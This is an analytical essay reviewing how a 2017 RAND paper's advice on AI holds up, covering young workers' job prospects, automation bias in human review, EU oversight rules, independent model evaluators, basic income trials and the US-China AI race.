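
The 2017 framework doesn't easily account for the gap between younger and older workers. It puts a 23-year-old developer and a 45-year-old developer in the same cell because they have the same occupation, but only the younger one's prospects have clearly worsened.

As a possible explanation, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from a textbook, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In the payroll data, occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge had slower job growth for young workers, while those that rely on tacit knowledge had faster job growth for experienced workers. The finding about tacit knowledge holds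 after the researchers adjust for education, but the one about codified knowledge loses statistical significance.

How people use AI seems to matter as well. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and accounting is one of the occupations where they do this most. The researchers found no similar decline linked to using Claude as a helper.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, instead distinguish jobs by which parts a machine takes over. If it takes over the simple parts, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. If it takes over the difficult parts, more people qualify and pay tends to fall. On this account, two equally exposed occupations could have opposite results. Pay has not clearly moved either way so far. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found little difference in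 base salaries between more and less exposed jobs, though they could not see bonuses or shares. The two effects may be cancelling out, or employers may be slow to change salaries.

Both explanations seem more useful than chaos and response time because they account for differences within an occupation. The age gap also suggests that deskilling matters more than Osoba and Welser thought. They imagined workers choosing not to learn a skill that machines were taking over, but the payroll data suggest that young people may want to learn and be unable to get the first job where they would do so. Price (2026) warns in the RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers assume too early that automation is permanent.

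### From occupations to tasks

Osoba and Welser borrowed another image from Moravec, who compared machines' growing abilities to a flood that covers the low ground first. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) reports research that supports this comparison. AI is improving gradually across many workplace tasks at once, without sudden jumps in a few. If that continues, AI will take over parts of many occupations before it takes over all of any one, and a ranking of occupations will miss most of the change.

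RAND's more recent paper *Automating Knowledge Work*, published on 21 May 2026, sets out a framework for deciding when and how to use AI for knowledge tasks, according to a summary on Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion website. An accounting firm could consider when and how to use AI to check invoices or prepare a tax return without predicting what will happen to accountants' jobs.

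## What did the paper recommend, and does the advice hold up?

Osoba and Welser ended their paper with four themes and gave advice on each. Some of the advice is specific enough for an outsider to check whether a government has followed it.

| Theme | Advice | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can attend to far more information than people | Give government its own access to AI expertise | Partly. "Access" could mean a large institute or one adviser |
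| Reliance on machines reduces resilience | List dependences on AI, keep less automated fallbacks, require disclosure and human audits, put a human in the loop where stakes are high | Mostly. It's easy to see whether a list or an audit exists, but hard to tell whether the human in the loop is any use |
| Disruption may be fast | Make regulation adaptive and consider options such as basic income | Barely. One meeting is enough to "consider" something |
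| The United States may not keep its lead | Invest on a "race-to-the-moon" scale, improve science education, admit foreign talent | Partly. Visas and test scores are easy to count, but the scale of investment is open to interpretation |

### Expertise inside government

On the first theme, Osoba and Welser concluded that government needs its own AI expertise. A program can watch thousands of camera feeds continuously, while a guard can watch only a few at once. Whoever owns such programs can therefore notice and act on things that once required a large staff, and officials without similar help will fall behind.

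The American government has since adopted a similar aim. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced models, according to *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute already does such work, including the hacking tests on OpenAI's models.

The British tests showed that the institute could find out what a model does without being able to build one. This is a fair answer to the objection that officials will always know less than the people they are checking, because companies pay far more than governments, and that a weak public body might even lend official approval to claims it can't assess. But the institute tested the models with their safeguards off, which is hard to arrange without the developer's help, so expertise is much less useful to a government that has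 no right to examine the systems.

### The Flash Crash and the price of fallbacks

Osoba and Welser called their second theme "diminished resilience", the fragility that comes from relying on artificial agents without knowing where or how much. Their example was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon a mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two American market regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and sold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. The fall in prices spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60 percent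 different from those moments earlier.

The selling program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so the Flash Crash is an example of fast automation rather than AI. It still fits the theme because each firm understood its own program, but nobody knew how the programs would behave together.

Osoba and Welser recommended that organisations list where they depend on artificial agents and keep less automated ways of doing the same work. The obvious objection is cost, because a bank that keeps staff able to process loans by hand pays for skills it rarely uses, while a rival that dismisses those staff can charge less.

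Jackson's July 2026 RAND paper contains the best reply. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees. Jackson expects AI agents to lead to more of these accidents. He therefore recommends keeping manual or older systems for essential infrastructure, even at some expense, and limiting how fast agents can act. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

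He also argues that resilience is a competitive advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. The first country to get it loses 96 a year to accidents and misuse, for a net gain of 4. The second starts five years later but is slightly better prepared, so it loses 5 percent less, or 91.2, for a net gain of 8.8. Its total net gains overtake the first country's a little over nine years after the first country started.

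That result depends heavily on losses being nearly as large as benefits. If the first country loses only 40 a year, its net gain is 60 and the second country's is 62, so the second takes 155 years to catch up. Jackson accepts that risk management matters less when accidents do less damage. His argument is a good reason to take some precautions against a bad future, but it doesn't show that this future will happen.

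### Why not let machines regulate machines?

Osoba and Welser opposed using machines to monitor artificial agents that are too fast for people to follow. An automated regulator might have to be as complex as the system it regulates, and it would then need a regulator of its own.

The first half of their argument resembles a result by W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In its simplest form, if no single response has the same effect on two different disturbances, then:

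number of possible outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If a system can go wrong in 100 ways and its regulator has 10 responses, there will still be at least 10 different outcomes. The regulator needs 100 responses to hold the system to one outcome.

But a regulator often only has to prevent disaster, and rarely has to hold a system to one exact outcome. A very simple device can be enough. During the Flash Crash, for example, the futures exchange's computers halted trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied and then recovered. A five-second pause is also simple enough for a person to understand and test, so it doesn't need another regulator to oversee it.

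The argument is therefore strong against using one AI system to approve every decision of another, but weak against speed limits and automatic stops. It also counts against the authors' preference for human oversight. If a regulator must match the complexity of what it regulates, a tired official monitoring many alerts is also poorly suited to the job.

### How much does a human in the loop help?

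Osoba and Welser wanted a person to review an artificial agent's actions when the stakes are high. They also stressed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. These positions are hard to combine because the bias affects the person who is supposed to catch the errors.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

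| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

If those rates hold across the 40 later images, the inexperienced readers rated about 62 percent correctly and the very experienced about 71 percent. The suggestions alone were right 70 percent of the time, so human review made the result worse among inexperienced readers and barely better among very experienced ones. But the researchers chose the error rate and invented the suggestions, so these figures don't carry over directly to a hospital.

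How an organisation sets up the review also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions about greenhouse gas figures in company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency that makes its staff justify every override in writing should therefore expect fewer overrides.

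AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, are even harder to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to the requests they approve. They also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills people need to supervise it, which is similar to the deskilling that Osoba and Welser feared. Their remedies include rotating supervisors and adding deliberate pauses.

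The most promising fix is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes that Buçinca and colleagues found this reduces over-reliance, though people like and trust such designs less. It suits a judge or a radiologist, who has one decision to make and some time to consider it, but it doesn't work for overseeing an agent that takes hundreds of steps an hour or for responding to a market crash that lasts minutes.

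The EU's AI Act now relies on the same idea. It requires developers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to override or stop the system and to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border work.

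These rules don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Enforcement will be awkward. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with a requirement for "effective" oversight. An inspector can check that a system has a stop button, but can't see whether anyone would press it. Inspectors could test this by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch, much as Dratsch's team did.

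Human audits probably work better than human approval, because auditors can choose what to examine and spend weeks on it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, covers four outside organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

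These arrangements are voluntary, whereas Osoba and Welser wanted government to require disclosure and audits. A company that dislikes its auditors' findings might not renew the agreement. Another limitation is that the evaluators study developers, while the 2017 paper describes fragility mostly in the banks, courts and power companies that use the developers' products.

### Fast disruption and basic income

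Osoba and Welser thought AI might change the economy faster than legislators could respond, so they wanted regulation that adapts. The EU's changes of June 2026, made less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, are a fair test of what this means in practice. The EU loosened regulation by delaying its main safety rules, and tightened it by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

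The paper recommends adaptive regulation, but companies have more reason to lobby for delay when a law is easy to change, and firms that prepared early get nothing for it. Legislators could reduce the problem by deciding in advance when they will review a rule and what evidence would change it, but the paper's general recommendation leaves those difficult decisions open.

The authors thought governments should consider basic income, a regular payment with no conditions, among other options. The best American evidence is from Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40, to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison.

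Those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. In a later revision of the paper, the last two estimates rose to 3.9 points and $2,000. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure and did not find better jobs, though some younger ones may have gone back to education. In a companion paper on health, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress and food insecurity fell at first but the improvement didn't last.

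Critics can fairly say that people worked less and gained little from it. Supporters can answer that the reduction was small for a payment of $12,000 a year and would matter less if jobs were scarce. The trial can't settle the disagreement, because participants lived in an economy with plenty of jobs and knew the money would stop after three years.

Cost is the bigger obstacle. Paying $1,000 a month to about 265 million American adults would take roughly $3.2 trillion a year before any savings or new taxes, a little under half of what the federal government spent in 2025. That is a lot to spend on preparing for economy-wide job losses, which AI has not yet caused and may not cause.

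The case for a narrower payment is stronger. The payroll data suggest that the people losing out are mostly young workers whom employers never hired. Unemployment benefits and wage insurance, which the White House favoured in 2016, go to people who have already had a job. A cash payment would also reach people who have not, and limiting it to young people looking for work would make it far cheaper.

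### Talent, money and the race with China

In their last theme, Osoba and Welser warn that the United States should stop assuming its own superiority. American companies still make the strongest AI models, but many American businesses now build on Chinese ones. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. Firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. The warning holds up here, since a country can have the best models and still lose customers to cheaper ones.

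The investment the paper recommended has arrived, but unexpectedly, most of it comes from private investors, who have little reason to pay for fallbacks or public testing. Jackson puts American investment in advanced AI at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. By comparison, Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, estimated that the Apollo programme cost $257 billion in 2020 dollars.

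American science education looks less weak than the call to improve it implies. In the OECD's 2025 PISA tests of 15-year-olds, 13 percent of American students were top performers in science, against an average of 7 percent. Mathematics results were only average. American science scores have been flat since the tests began, and Chalkbeat (2026) explains that the country has moved up the rankings mainly because scores elsewhere fell faster. Too few American schools and students took part for the OECD to rule out bias in the results.

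American policy on foreign talent has moved the other way. In September 2025 President Trump raised the fee for a new H-1B visa, the main work permit for skilled foreigners, to $100,000. He said he wanted to protect Americans from losing jobs to lower-paid foreigners, according to BNN Bloomberg's *What to know about Trump's US$100,000 H-1B visa fee* (2026). A federal judge voided the fee after 20 states challenged it, CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* reports, and in July 2026 a court refused to revive it. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the administration renewed the fee that September anyway and added further restrictions.

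The administration's argument has some force now that young Americans are finding it harder to get a first job in software. But it's about ordinary programmers, while Osoba and Welser wanted people who could advance AI. A flat fee doesn't separate the two groups well, because a large AI company can afford $100,000 for a leading researcher but a university or a start-up often can't.

The moon-race comparison is more doubtful. The case for racing is that a rival who reaches very advanced AI first might gain a lasting military and economic advantage, and might be less careful with the technology. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* describes leading American and Chinese companies as already racing towards artificial general intelligence. It also warns that nobody can know how AI will develop or change national security, and urges policymakers to compare competing strategies.

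Many people inside the industry now want to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

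David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies do often gain from rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, so small firms would be exempt, but a challenger would have to follow them just as it began to catch up.

The objection about China is harder to answer. Waiting 60 to 90 days would use up a good part of a lead that may be only months long, and a rival who ignored the rule would benefit. That is why the July letter asked for an international effort. After meeting President Xi in November, Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

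Osoba and Welser did not have to weigh any of this because they had set aside the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. Without that danger, the main downside of going faster is the expense. The moon race also had a clear end point, and a failed rocket mostly harmed the country that launched it. Jackson thinks the benefits of AI will build up over many years and its accidents can spread across borders, so a country that develops advanced AI first could still end up behind.
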